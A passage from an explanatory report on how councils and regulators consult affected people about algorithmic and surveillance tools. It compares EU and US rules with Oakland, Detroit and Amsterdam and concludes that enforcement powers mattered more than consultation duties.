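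The EU AI Act requires even less of a welfare office. Before first using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights. They have to describe whom the system is likely to affect, what could go wrong, how humans will oversee it and how people can complain, and then notify a regulator. The binding text does not require them to speak to anyone affected, though a recital, which helps to interpret the law, says they could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

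An office could therefore meet this duty by writing a careful document on its own. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Even on the original timetable, the duty would be only a few months old, too new for anyone to know whether regulators will require more than a completed form.

US federal guidance from March 2024 was more specific about whom to ask. It directed agencies to consult affected communities about AI that affects people's rights, and to use what they heard in their decisions. The guidance that replaced it in April 2025 refers to feedback from "end users and the public". For a system that scores benefit claims, the end users could be caseworkers. Claimants are still part of the public, but agencies no longer have to consult them specifically. Both documents are instructions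 from the White House budget office to federal agencies, and neither gives claimants a right they can enforce in court. A new administration can also easily rewrite a duty that exists only in guidance, as this change shows.

### What separated results from paperwork

Oakland's council has mostly accepted the commission's rules for using tools but rejected its advice against using them. It adopted the warrant policy and the 2022 rules on licence plate readers. It did not suspend the readers in 2021, and in 2025 it approved the Flock contract against the commission's advice. Similarly, Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted the whole Smart Check project stopped, and the city instead dropped some of the variables. The main exception is Oakland's 2019 ban on facial recognition, which a council can pass without a commission.

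Stronger procedures did not make the politicians more willing to say no. Oakland has the more demanding law, but its council approved the Flock contract by seven to one. In Detroit, which had broken its own ordinance, the council came within one vote of dropping ShotSpotter. The votes suggest that where elected politicians hold the veto, the result depends mainly on who they are and what their voters want. They do not show that weak laws work better, because they concerned different tools in different years.

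The laws made a clearer difference to what outsiders could find out and enforce. Oakland's commission obtained records that contradicted police policy, and the right to sue led to a settlement. Detroit residents spent three years winning a ruling that the city had broken the law, while the contracts continued. Penalties probably matter more than how the duty to consult is worded. If posting a report late cancelled the contract, the police and the supplier would both have a reason to post the report on time.

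Expertise matters too, but stakeholders also need the power to act on it. A German works council can hire an expert at the employer's cost and then withhold its agreement. Oakland's commissioners had some expertise but could not make the police produce the data. Detroit's residents had neither expertise nor power, and a report that many of them seem not to have read did little to help.

These comparisons rest on very few cases. Oakland's record owes a lot to one person, Hofer, who campaigned for the commission, chaired it and twice led an organisation that sued the city. Another city could copy the ordinance and have nobody willing to do what he did. Civil liberties groups with lawyers also take an interest in police surveillance, whereas a claimant with a bad score may struggle to find a lawyer.

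Researchers could learn more by comparing the other places that have such laws. They could record how often each council refused a tool, how often departments broke the rules and what happened when they did. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* reports that 25 US jurisdictions had passed some version of such a law by 2021. The comparison could also include similar cities without an ordinance, since a council may reject an unpopular contract whether or not the law requires a hearing.
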